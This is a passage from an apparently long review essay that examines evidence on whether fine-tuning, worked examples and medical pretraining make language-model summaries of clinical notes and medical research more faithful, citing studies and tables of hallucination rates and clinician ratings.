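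This mechanism mainly affects answers from memory, where the medical evidence agrees with the general experiments. In summarising, the notes supply the facts, so damaged recall matters only when the model expands an abbreviation or explains a term. But Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts also weakened the model's attention (the internal weight it gives to parts of its input) to the name of the person in the question. If it similarly weakened attention to a drug's name in a patient's notes, summaries would get worse too, but this is an inference.

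### Reference summaries that contain more than the notes

Doctors' summaries, which seem an ideal source of training examples, often contain facts that are missing from the notes. Adams and colleagues used MIMIC-III to build a dataset in which the reference is the doctor's account of a hospital stay and the input is every note written before discharge. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in the references appeared in the notes. An automatic check classed 59% of reference sentences as unsupported. In one such sentence, a patient with a cough receives a cough medicine with codeine, but the matching notes mention the cough and not the medicine.

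When a doctor's summary contains facts that are missing from the patient's notes, the doctor usually hasn't made a mistake. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) lists several other reasons: the dataset may lack some of the notes, the event may have happened on the day of discharge, staff may never have written it down, or it may be recorded only in a table of results. Human-written lay summaries of research also contain many facts that are not in the abstracts.

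The training objective explains why this matters. Supervised fine-tuning maximises log P(y | x), where x is now the notes and y the doctor's summary. The calculation contains no term for whether x supports y. Suppose that, after a certain kind of note, a fraction q of the reference summaries add a drug dose that the notes do not contain, and that the model gives such an addition a probability p. Its average penalty at that point is

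−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q, so the penalty is lowest when the model adds a dose exactly as often as the doctors do. If 30% of the references add one, a model that does the same has an average penalty of 0.61. A more careful model that adds a dose only 1% of the time has a penalty of 1.39, and training will push it to add doses more often.

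But the doctor knew the dose, whereas the model can learn only which doses are common for similar patients. As a result, it adds details as often as the doctors did but often gets them wrong.

The two rates match exactly only if the model has trained long enough to fit the references and chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. A model that always writes the most probable continuation would never include an addition with a probability of 30% and would always include one with a probability of 60%. Other kinds of training change the objective, for example by rewarding faithful summaries, as in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026).

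### Cleaning the references

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested the effect of unsupported facts in reference summaries by removing them. The references were discharge instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital wrote for patients. The input was the section of the same record that describes the hospital stay for other clinicians. Two sixth-year medical students marked 286 hallucinations, including a few contradictions, in 100 of these references. They compared each reference only with that section, so some of the facts they marked were probably elsewhere in the record.

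The researchers then deleted or replaced the marked passages. They used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples. Each version summarised the same 20 records, and the students marked the results without knowing which model had written which summary.

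| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Training Llama 2 on cleaned reference summaries cut its hallucinations by 40% without making it leave more out. For an invented test record, the version trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for the patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in the record. The version trained on cleaned summaries generated an instruction to keep taking the usual medicines. Both outputs wrongly included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

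The rate of 2.60 for the model trained on original summaries is close to the doctors' 2.86, as expected from the argument about the training loss, but the types of unsupported claim differ. Unsupported times and dates were common in the doctors' summaries (35 in 100 summaries) but appeared only once in Llama 2's 20. Unsupported medical conditions were more frequent in the model's summaries (16 in 20) than in the doctors' (52 in 100). A hundred examples may be enough for a model to learn to add unsupported claims, but too few for it to learn which kinds doctors add.

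The sample is also small. The counts varied so much between summaries that the drop of 1.05 is only about one and a half standard errors, treating the two sets of summaries as independent samples. GPT-4 produced a total of 14 hallucinations with original examples, 8 with cleaned ones and 9 with none, and Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference marginal. They did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that clean references are better than the original ones, but not that fine-tuning on clean references is better than no fine-tuning.

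Two other results support the same conclusion. Hegselmann and colleagues also trained LED, an older summarisation model, on about 21,000 uncleaned summaries, and the students gave its output a median of 3 out of 5 for consistency with the source. The doctors' summaries also received a 3, whereas Llama 2 received a 4 after training on 100 summaries that the researchers had cleaned and polished. In a separate test of word overlap, a version of LED trained on about 80,000 summaries had the highest ROUGE scores, presumably because it imitated the doctors most closely. Adams and colleagues used a model to rewrite unsupported sentences in the MIMIC-III references. Automatic scores and human reviewers both rated summarisers trained on the rewritten references as more faithful than those trained on the originals.

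Of all the mechanisms, this one has the most direct evidence from medical summarising. A similar risk arises when a model answers from memory, with no source in the prompt, if the training answers go beyond what the model has already learned. In both cases, the training text contains information that the model has no access to, and the model learns to write as if it had that information.

### Loss of general skills

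Medical training can also weaken abilities that the medical text doesn't train, such as following instructions. This matters because a prompt such as "use only the notes" works only if the model follows it. Li and colleagues had to exclude PMC-LLaMA, a medical model trained on papers and textbooks, from part of their study because it often failed to follow the prompts and produced repetitive or invented text. The original LLaMA, a general model, gave usable output in the same test, so the added training probably caused the failures, though this isn't proven.

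*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) treats this forgetting as a major obstacle to using language models for clinical documents. The researchers merged GatorTronLlama, a clinical model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model tuned to follow instructions. On tasks that included radiology and discharge summaries, the merged models kept their clinical skill and also followed instructions. Another remedy is to mix general examples into the medical training data. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 17% of the training examples were medical and the rest were general.

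Medical training does not always cause this loss. Doll and colleagues tested their Qwen models on general benchmarks after German medical training and found no serious forgetting, and several scores rose slightly. These benchmarks cover school subjects, arithmetic, science questions and the completion of short stories, and a model can do well on them without following a detailed prompt. The same group's other study found that medical training made models worse at following instructions, so general knowledge may well survive training that weakens this ability.

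For long inputs, the argument is mostly inference. Hospital stays in the dataset that Adams and colleagues built average 29 notes and 7,553 tokens. Zhong and colleagues capped their medical training examples at 2,048 tokens, and flashcards are much shorter. A model trained on such material gets no practice at finding a fact on the tenth page of a record or at noticing that a later note corrects an earlier one. These studies did not test whether the model loses an ability it had before.

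The evidence on expressing doubt is more direct. In Med-HALT, the fine-tuned model did worse on the two tests that require rejecting the question or all the listed answers. Its accuracy on made-up questions fell from 74.8% to 53.2%, and its score on questions where the right choice was "none of the above" fell from 35.8 to −11.5. It improved slightly on the third test, which measures false confidence, so it did not become overconfident in every respect. Still, the losses are consistent with training data in which every question has an answer, and with a finding that models tuned on scientific text sound more confident while being less certain.

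Poor instruction-following and trouble with long inputs mainly affect summaries of a given source. Reluctance to express doubt affects both summaries and answers from memory, since a summary has to keep the "possible" in "possible pneumonia", but researchers have measured it mainly on answers from memory. Training data can also teach a model to express doubt. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which the model didn't know half the facts and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". After training on it, the model declined to answer about four in ten test questions. It got 61.8% of the rest right, both at its best point in training and after 50 passes through the data. When trained on the original answers, it answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points.

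## Does adaptation make summaries of patient records more faithful?

In two well-known studies of patient record summaries, clinicians gave their best ratings to a general model with worked examples in its prompt. A more recent study favoured a medical model, but the study came from the model's developer. Few researchers have asked clinicians to rate the same model with and without adaptation, so most of the evidence shows which system wrote better summaries but not whether adaptation improved them.

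### Worked examples in the prompt

The best-known result comes from *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). The Stanford group tested six open models (FLAN-T5, FLAN-UL2, Alpaca, Med-Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on four tasks. The models condensed the findings of a radiology report into its conclusion (the "impression"), reduced a patient's message to a single question, listed a patient's medical problems from an intensive-care progress note, and turned a conversation between doctor and patient into an assessment and plan.

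For in-context learning, the researchers searched the training data for the records most similar to the one being summarized and put them in the prompt with their expert summaries. For fine-tuning, they used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the fixed original weights at lower precision. They fine-tuned only open models, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

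In almost every case, adding one example to the prompt considerably improved the automatic scores, which measure how closely a summary resembles the expert's. Fine-tuning usually improved the better open models more than one example did. With enough examples, though, most models scored higher than FLAN-T5, the best fine-tuned model. Small changes to the prompt also affected the scores. On chest x-ray reports, GPT-3.5 scored 35.5 out of 100 for overlap of medical terms when described in the prompt as a medical expert, 30.7 when given no role, and 28.5 when described as a wizard in Middle Earth.

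GPT-4 with as many examples as its prompt could hold scored best overall, so Van Veen and colleagues compared it with human experts. This "adapted" model was therefore a general model that the researchers had given examples but no medical training.

Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which. Five radiologists judged the summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital doctors judged those of patient questions and progress notes, with 100 cases for each task. The researchers left out conversations because they were too long to read in bulk. The physicians rated the two summaries as equal in 45% of cases, GPT-4's as better in 36% and the expert's as better in 19%. These percentages cover correctness, completeness and conciseness. On correctness alone, GPT-4 did significantly better overall and on two of the three tasks.

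Van Veen and colleagues also report the share of summaries that contained each of three types of error:

| Type of error | GPT-4 with examples | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Inventing new information (hallucination) | 5% | 12% |

GPT-4 therefore hallucinated in less than half as many summaries as the experts did. But the study defined a hallucination as information that a reader could not infer from the input text. A radiologist who writes an impression during routine care has seen the scan and may know the patient's history, so some of what the study counted as experts' hallucinations may have been true. Others were mistakes, such as a urinary tract infection that one expert wrongly included in a problem list. The physician reviewing that list assumed that the model had made the infection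 up.

Bednarczyk and colleagues open their 2025 review by questioning whether the design and evaluation of Van Veen and colleagues' study support the claim that models can outperform experts. They do not list their objections, but some problems they found across the field apply to this study. Only 2 of the 30 studies they reviewed tested a model on data outside the set used to develop it, and both relied on automatic scores alone. Van Veen and colleagues took their prompt examples and test cases from the same datasets, so GPT-4 always had examples in the same style as the test cases to copy. It might do worse at a hospital that had not prepared such examples.

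The inputs were also short. The radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens across datasets, and the progress notes about 1,000. The notes from a whole hospital stay can run to many thousands. Bednarczyk and colleagues doubt that hospitals need software to write radiology impressions, which was the task in about half of the studies they reviewed. However, the Stanford study was the only one of the 30 to assess risks to patients. Its physicians considered what might happen if the worse of two differing summaries were used. They rated the experts' summaries as slightly riskier than GPT-4's, in both the likelihood of harm (14% against 12%) and its extent (22% against 16%).

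In 2026, Khoruzhaya and colleagues still cited the 45% and 36% figures as evidence of how well models summarise records, although those figures describe a model from 2023.

The physicians also never compared GPT-4 given examples with GPT-4 given none, which is a bigger gap for the question of adaptation. *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five other commercial systems, in versions available in 2024: Tongyi Qianwen, ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Bard and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two surgeons and a radiologist scored impressions of Chinese radiology reports from 1 to 5, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

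On CT reports, giving the models three examples instead of none raised the average conciseness score by 1.53 points but correctness by only 0.18. On ultrasound reports, the gains were 1.65 and 0.32. For PET-CT, a combined scan with much longer reports, only four of the systems could fit three examples in their prompts, and correctness rose by just 0.03. The examples mostly taught the models to be brief. This agrees with a small experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues, in which GPT-4 hallucinated about as often with no examples as with five cleaned ones.

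### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own documents

Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) moved on to longer documents in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization*. They removed the section describing the course of the stay from 270,033 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, then had models write that section from the remaining text. This text included the final diagnosis and the instructions for the patient, so the task was easier than summarising raw notes.

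The researchers fine-tuned three open models using QLoRA, with 2,000 training examples for each of three length ranges. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one example in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, had automatic scores comparable to GPT-4's. Five clinicians then rated the summaries of 30 cases, with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, for comprehensiveness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency. They significantly preferred GPT-4's summaries to both Llama 2's and the original doctors' (p < 0.001). *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports that, in the published plots, GPT-4 averaged between 4 and 5 out of 5, while the fine-tuned Llama 2 and the doctors had lower scores that were similar to each other.

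Llama 2 probably ended up roughly level with the doctors because it had learned from their summaries. But GPT-4 was also a much more capable model, and the clinicians did not rate Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning made Llama 2 more or less faithful. It does support choosing GPT-4 over a fine-tuned Llama 2, at least in 2024. GPT-4's automatic scores also held up better as the inputs grew longer.

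The dangers of fine-tuning are easier to see when the source leaves out much of what the summary has to cover. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 14,479 letters from the radiation oncology department of a German university hospital. They trained the model to write each letter from the table at its head, which gives the diagnoses, past treatment and the treatment planned or recommended. The letters also report the doctor's examination findings and the patient's decisions, but the table often contains neither.

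In one of the ten test cases, a woman with rectal cancer had refused surgery. The table mentioned a plan to evaluate whether brachytherapy, a form of internal radiotherapy, was possible. The generated letter described a gynaecological examination that had found a large tumour growing into the bowel wall. It also stated that the patient had agreed to brachytherapy and had an appointment for it on 10 August. The real letter described a tumour of 2 to 3 centimetres and stated that the patient was against brachytherapy because of its risks.

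Hou and colleagues traced some statements of this kind to the habits of a particular doctor. When the table for one of his letters contained "planned treatment", the model wrote that the patient had agreed. When the table contained "recommended treatment", the model always wrote that the patient needed time to think. Such guesses can be right, as when the model correctly put the consultation for a letter dated Monday 18 February 2019 on the previous Friday, since the department's doctors usually wrote their letters one working day later. But a record of a patient's consent needs to be based on what the patient said, and the model had no information about that.

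Five physicians gave the ten letters an average of 2.9 out of 4 for correctness, where 3 means minor inaccuracies that do not matter to the case. Their instructions were to ignore dates missing from the input, so invented appointment dates did not lower the score. The physicians still rated the letters' practical benefit at 3.4, and Hou and colleagues estimate that a doctor could review most letters in a minute or less.

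Fine-tuning made the models more useful for this kind of work. On a related case-summarisation task, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote text unrelated to the patient before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised its ROUGE-1 score from 0.16 to 0.35. But ROUGE does not measure whether summaries contain invented facts.

Preparing the training data more carefully may limit the damage. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked on the notes that emergency doctors write when they transfer a patient to a ward. One of the researchers spent 200 hours with three emergency physicians improving the notes used for training. The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,500 patients' records. Fixed rules, not the model, filled in the test results, vital signs and medicines.

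The same three physicians rated notes for 50 other patients, giving 150 ratings of the system's notes and 150 of the doctors' own. They reported hallucinations in only five ratings of the system's notes, all with little risk to the patient. Faulty reasoning was a bigger problem. They judged its risk to be at the second-highest of five levels in 11 ratings of the system's notes and none of the doctors'.

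The doctors' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for overall correctness, and the system's averaged 4.52. Hartman and colleagues also report "incorrectness" rates of 2.0% and 9.6%. These are apparently not shares of false statements, because they exactly match the shortfall from full marks (0.48 is 9.6% of 5). A more direct comparison is how often the physicians gave less than full marks for correctness, which they did in 52 of 150 ratings of the system's notes and 14 of 150 ratings of the doctors' notes.

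SCALE, an automatic measure of faithfulness, gave the opposite result. It uses a language model to estimate how well the source supports a text, and it scored the system's notes 0.69 and the doctors' notes 0.46. SCALE penalises details that the doctors knew from meeting their patients but that are missing from the source notes. Physicians reviewing the record may not penalise those details, so the system's notes may have been closer to their source but less correct.

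The three physicians had helped to prepare the training data, and the lead author works for the company Abstractive Health. Both facts might bias the evaluation in the system's favour, so its lower ratings are more convincing. But the researchers did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so the low number of hallucinations could be due to the cleaned data, the fixed rules or the base model.

### Medical models compared with general ones

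The systems above were trained on a particular summarising task. Medical models have broader training, which might help them understand a record even if they have never seen a summary of that type. Van Veen and colleagues tested this by comparing Alpaca, a general model, with Med-Alpaca, a version further trained on medical questions and answers. Med-Alpaca did worse in most combinations of dataset and number of examples, so the researchers dropped both models before the main analysis. They point out that the extra training had made Med-Alpaca better at answering medical questions, which is a different task from summarising. This is the cleanest comparison here, but it covers only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The scores measured resemblance to expert summaries, so they do not show that Med-Alpaca made more unsupported claims.

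Aali and colleagues included one model with medical pretraining, Clinical-T5-Large, which also scored lower than the fine-tuned Llama 2 on the main automatic measures. This result is weak evidence about medical training, because Clinical-T5-Large can process only 512 tokens at a time and even the shortest group of inputs averaged 711.

In Hu and colleagues' study of Chinese radiology reports, two medical models often failed to produce a usable summary. The table shows the percentage of summaries generated from prompts without examples that were free of defects such as cut-off, repeated or missing text.

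| Model | Type | CT | PET-CT | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-7B | Medical | 96 | 62 | 97 |
| ChatGLM-Med | Medical | 90 | 51 | 77 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | General | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | General | 98 | 99 | 100 |

Adding an example reduced HuatuoGPT's share of usable impressions to 46% for PET-CT and 71% for ultrasound. This fits the evidence that medical training can weaken a model's ability to follow a prompt. However, the general models had other advantages too, because HuatuoGPT comes from a Baichuan model about half the size of the one in the table, and ChatGLM-Med comes from an earlier version of ChatGLM. The clinicians scored only the commercial systems, so the number of false statements in the medical models' usable impressions is unknown.

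The strongest result in favour of medical models comes from *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025). It compared GPT-4o with medical models from John Snow Labs, the researchers' employer. Doctors wrote 500 new test cases, about a quarter of them for summarising, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Doctors then compared the outputs without knowing which model had written them.

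The doctors preferred the 8-billion-weight medical model's summaries for factuality in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 25%, and rated the two equal in 22%. The medical model also led on clinical relevance (48% to 25%) and conciseness (42% to 25%). When the models answered questions about a patient's notes, its lead on factuality was smaller, at 35% to 24%. If these results hold up, a hospital could get better summaries from a small model run on its own computers than from a leading commercial model of 2024.

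But doctors' preferences don't show how many unsupported claims each model made. Suppose doctors compare 100 pairs of summaries. In 47 pairs, the medical model makes no unsupported claims and GPT-4o makes one. In 25 pairs, GPT-4o makes none and the medical model makes three. In the other 28 pairs, neither makes any. The doctors would prefer the medical model almost twice as often as GPT-4o, even though it made 75 unsupported claims and GPT-4o made 47. The real numbers could equally favour the medical model by more than the preferences suggest. A tie may mean that both summaries had no unsupported claims or that both were equally bad.

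The rating criteria add to the uncertainty. Kocaman and colleagues defined factuality as accuracy and consistency with established medical knowledge, not as faithfulness to the patient's record. They did not ask the doctors to rate completeness, so a short summary could score well by leaving out anything difficult. They acknowledge that their models' lead on conciseness may come from being trained specifically to be brief. Such training could also have improved the factuality ratings.

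The doctors disagreed a lot about factuality. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was between −0.10 and 0.14 for a single rater, depending on the formula. When they repeated their ratings two weeks later, about 83% of their answers were unchanged, so they apparently had fairly stable standards that differed from one another's. Random answers alone would not produce a lead of 47% to 25%, so the preference is probably real, but it is hard to tell what it was based on.

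The paper is also inconsistent about who these doctors were. One passage describes them as external hires with no previous exposure to the models. Another calls them employees of the organisation and gives this as a reason for hiding which model wrote each output. A later passage describes them as outside contractors who had worked with the company before. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of bias, but a rater who knows a company's products may still recognise their style. Kocaman and colleagues recommend that future studies use fully independent reviewers.

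Replacing the doctors with a language model would not solve this. Kocaman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and its ratings differed considerably from the doctors', possibly because it rated its own writing more highly. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* relies even more heavily on a model judge. GPT-4 wrote the reference summaries of synthetic discharge notes used for fine-tuning and also graded the results, so a model could score well partly by learning to write like GPT-4.

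CLEVER compares the medical model with GPT-4o rather than with the medical model's own base model, so its result does not show what the medical text contributed. This would still be true if independent doctors confirmed the result by counting errors.

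## Does adaptation make summaries of medical research more faithful?

Several groups have compared summaries of medical research from the same model with and without adaptation, a comparison that is mostly missing for patient records. Fine-tuning on experts' conclusions made summaries more complete, but doctors saw little change in how well the summaries agreed with the source. Medical models have shown no clear advantage over general ones when both had the relevant papers in the prompt.

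### Early tests on trials and reviews

Two studies asked people with medical training to check what general models wrote about medical research. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 summarised reports of 100 single clinical trials. Most of its mistakes were minor, and it left details out more often than it got them wrong. GPT-3 did worse at combining the trials behind 50 reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit whose experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and draw a joint conclusion. The material in the prompt supported most of GPT-3's conclusions, but more than half of them disagreed with the reviewers'. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT had the easier task of summarising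 the abstract of one Cochrane review at a time, where experts had already combined the evidence. Fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's summaries contained a factual inconsistency when it received only the objectives and main results. Errors were more common when it received more of the abstract.

Individual trials can support a summary's conclusion even when the evidence as a whole does not. Shaib and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 makes this error partly because it copies. In over 70% of its summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched sentences in the input. A sentence copied from one trial is faithful to that trial, but it misleads if the other trials disagree or the trial was of poor quality. GPT-3 also reported a benefit from treatment more often than the reviewers did.

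### Fine-tuning on reviewers' conclusions

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the gap between open-source and commercial large language models*, tested whether fine-tuning would help. They built a dataset, MedReview, from the abstracts of 8,161 Cochrane reviews. The input was each abstract's objectives and main results, and the desired output was the authors' conclusions. As in Tang and colleagues' study, the model never had to combine the trials itself.

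The researchers used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune three open models on 7,472 of these pairs, with a single pass through the data. PRIMERA and LongT5 were designed for summarising, while the third, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, is a general model. The table shows how closely their summaries of 295 other reviews matched the review authors' conclusions, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

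| Model | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LongT5-xl | 14.72 | 24.61 |
| LongT5-base | 14.67 | 23.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.21 | 19.91 |
| PRIMERA | 18.90 | 20.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.15 | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall gain of 9.89 points, but this is the gain for LongT5-xl alone. Llama 2 gained 2.70 points and PRIMERA 1.58. LongT5 had more room to improve because, without fine-tuning, it mostly copied opening sentences. When it summarized a review of whether hospitals should isolate newborn babies to stop infections spreading, it only restated one of the review's objectives. After fine-tuning, it wrote that there was no evidence to support or refute isolation, which matched the reviewers' conclusion. Mixtral 8x7B, a general model, reached a similar score of 24.87 with one worked example in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

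Seven doctors then compared summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the original Llama 2. They preferred the fine-tuned Llama 2 to the original in 59.2% of pairs according to the main text, or 58.7% (74 of 126) according to the supplementary counts. With so few pairs, a lead of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce. The doctors also gave reasons for their choices, and could give more than one:

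| Quality | Fine-tuned Llama 2 better | Original Llama 2 better |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 52 | 36 |
| Comprehensiveness | 50 | 23 |
| Consistency with the source | 40 | 34 |
| Specificity | 35 | 24 |

Although the doctors preferred the fine-tuned model, Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not guarantee truthful and accurate summaries. In their counts, the fine-tuned model won mainly by covering the key information and being easier to read. Its lead on consistency, meaning not contradicting the source, was six cases out of 126, which could easily be due to chance.

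The near tie on consistency may slightly understate the benefit of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned Llama 2 stated more findings and contradicted the source no more often, its error rate per claim may have fallen. But the researchers did not count claims, so this is a guess.

The fine-tuned models may also have learned to add information that is missing from the abstract. Reviewers base their conclusions on the full review and their own judgement, and the abstract contains only part of this. When Tang and colleagues checked the human-written conclusions against the abstracts alone, they found a fabricated-error rate of 28%, but they warn that the full reviews may support many of these statements. One abstract, for example, did not mention how severely patients' brain arteries had narrowed, but the review's results section did. A model trained on such conclusions therefore faces the same problem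 as one trained on doctors' summaries of incomplete notes. The doctors in Zhang and colleagues' study did not count such additions, because their definition of consistency covered only contradictions.

A second comparison, set up the opposite way, gives a similar result. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares a fine-tuned version of BART, an older and much smaller model, with three newer general models that were not fine-tuned. Each model wrote abstracts of research articles from their full text. Two resident doctors rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The ROUGE-L scores, again on a scale of 0 to 100, cover the whole test set.

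| Model | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 43.2 | 4.76 | 4.02 |
| GPT-4 | 24.2 | 4.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7 | 4.79 | 3.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.9 | 3.42 | 2.20 |

BART's overlap score was almost twice GPT-4's, but the doctors found the two about equally accurate. Fine-tuning had made BART's abstracts resemble the originals and cover more of their content. However, GPT-4's summary was more readable in 34 of the 50 cases, and BART's in only one. The result is encouraging for a hospital or publisher that cannot use a commercial model, because BART was about as accurate as GPT-4 despite being much smaller. The doctors did not rate BART without fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning contributed to its accuracy.

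Chen and colleagues also counted missing, inconsistent and hallucinated outputs, but in classification tasks and exam questions, not in summaries. When Llama 2 was asked to assign 315 texts on cancer research to topics, 102 of its outputs (32%) were hallucinated and 69 (22%) were inconsistent. "Hallucinated" meant that the output did not address the prompt, as when the model requested the list of topics, and "inconsistent" meant that the answer came in a varying format. Missing outputs, such as blank answers to exam questions, were rare in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Including one worked example in the prompt cut Llama 2's hallucinated outputs on the cancer task from 102 to none and its inconsistent ones from 69 to 23. Chen and colleagues found no failures of any of these types after fine-tuning. Adaptation therefore clearly helped Llama 2 do what the prompt required, but these counts do not show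 whether it also made false statements rarer.

### Medical models against general ones

Fine-tuning on summaries adapts a model to one task, but training on medical text in general might also help by teaching a model what trial results mean. Chen and colleagues tested this with PMC-LLaMA, which had further training on 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks. They fine-tuned it and Llama 2, both with 13 billion weights, on the same examples. Llama 2 scored higher on writing abstracts (18.6 against 16.8 for ROUGE-L) and on combining several studies into a review (9.3 against 0.6). The two models scored almost the same on two tasks that involved rewriting research in plain language.

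PMC-LLaMA's score of 0.6 suggests that it produced hardly any usable text, so the score is little evidence about faithfulness. The inputs were also often longer than Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens. PMC-LLaMA was built on the original LLaMA, not Llama 2, so this is not a true paired comparison.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, compared medical models with the base models they were adapted from. To avoid having to judge free text, they turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 multiple-choice questions. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model is given the studies that the reviewers used, as full text where the licence allows and otherwise as abstracts, so it cannot retrieve the wrong papers. The test does not score whether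 the model's citations support its statements.

The benchmark, MedEvidence, allows five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Insufficient data" is correct when the reviewers had too little data to analyse, and "uncertain effect" when they analysed the data but could not draw a definite conclusion. Random guessing would get about 20% right. Among 24 models from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong.

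The four medical models were the smaller and larger versions of OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT-o1. None did better than its base model, and most did worse. Polzak and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning does not improve performance on this task and tends to reduce it.

Part of this loss, however, came from how answers were formatted. The scoring counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched one of the five options. DeepSeek V3 lost credit on one question because it put the correct answer in bold. Each of the four medical models gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions. The smaller OpenBioLLM gave none, so it scored zero regardless of its comprehension. Several general models also fell below 60%, including the smaller Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

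The larger HuatuoGPT-o1 also struggled with long inputs. Its accuracy rose by 24.8 points when it was given abstracts instead of full articles, even though it had less information. DeepSeek R1 did 4.8 points better with full articles. These failures fit the earlier evidence that medical training can weaken general skills. They make the medical models poor tools for reviewing research, but they do not show that the models understood the evidence less well than their base models did.

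A newer comparison avoids the format problem. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested Google's MedGemma 27B against Gemma 27B, the general model it came from. The models wrote conclusions for 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In one condition, the prompt contained the abstracts of all the original studies. In two others, a search step fetched abstracts from a collection that was mostly irrelevant. In the last, the models were given only the title and relied on what they had learned in training. Three other language models graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

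| Material in the prompt | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of all the original studies | 2.72 | 2.58 |
| Five abstracts per search | 2.68 | 2.37 |
| Ten abstracts per search | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Title only | 2.17 | 1.77 |

When both models worked from memory, MedGemma's lead of 0.40 was statistically significant (p = 0.004). With all the abstracts in the prompt, the lead shrank to 0.14 and was not quite significant (p = 0.054). Annotators with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science also graded 20 of the meta-analyses. They found gaps of similar size, but neither was significant in such a small sample.

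Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying the evidence largely cancels the benefit of medical training. That is reasonable, although MedGemma scored higher in every row of the table, so a small benefit may remain. Giving Gemma the abstracts raised its score by 0.81, about six times MedGemma's lead when both models had them. This is the expected pattern if medical training mainly adds stored facts.

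MedMeta's scores measure agreement with published conclusions, not the number of unsupported claims, and the test predates MedGemma 2. But its paired comparison is fairer than those in MedEvidence, because a medical model could not fail just by wording its answer the wrong way.

### Weak and false evidence

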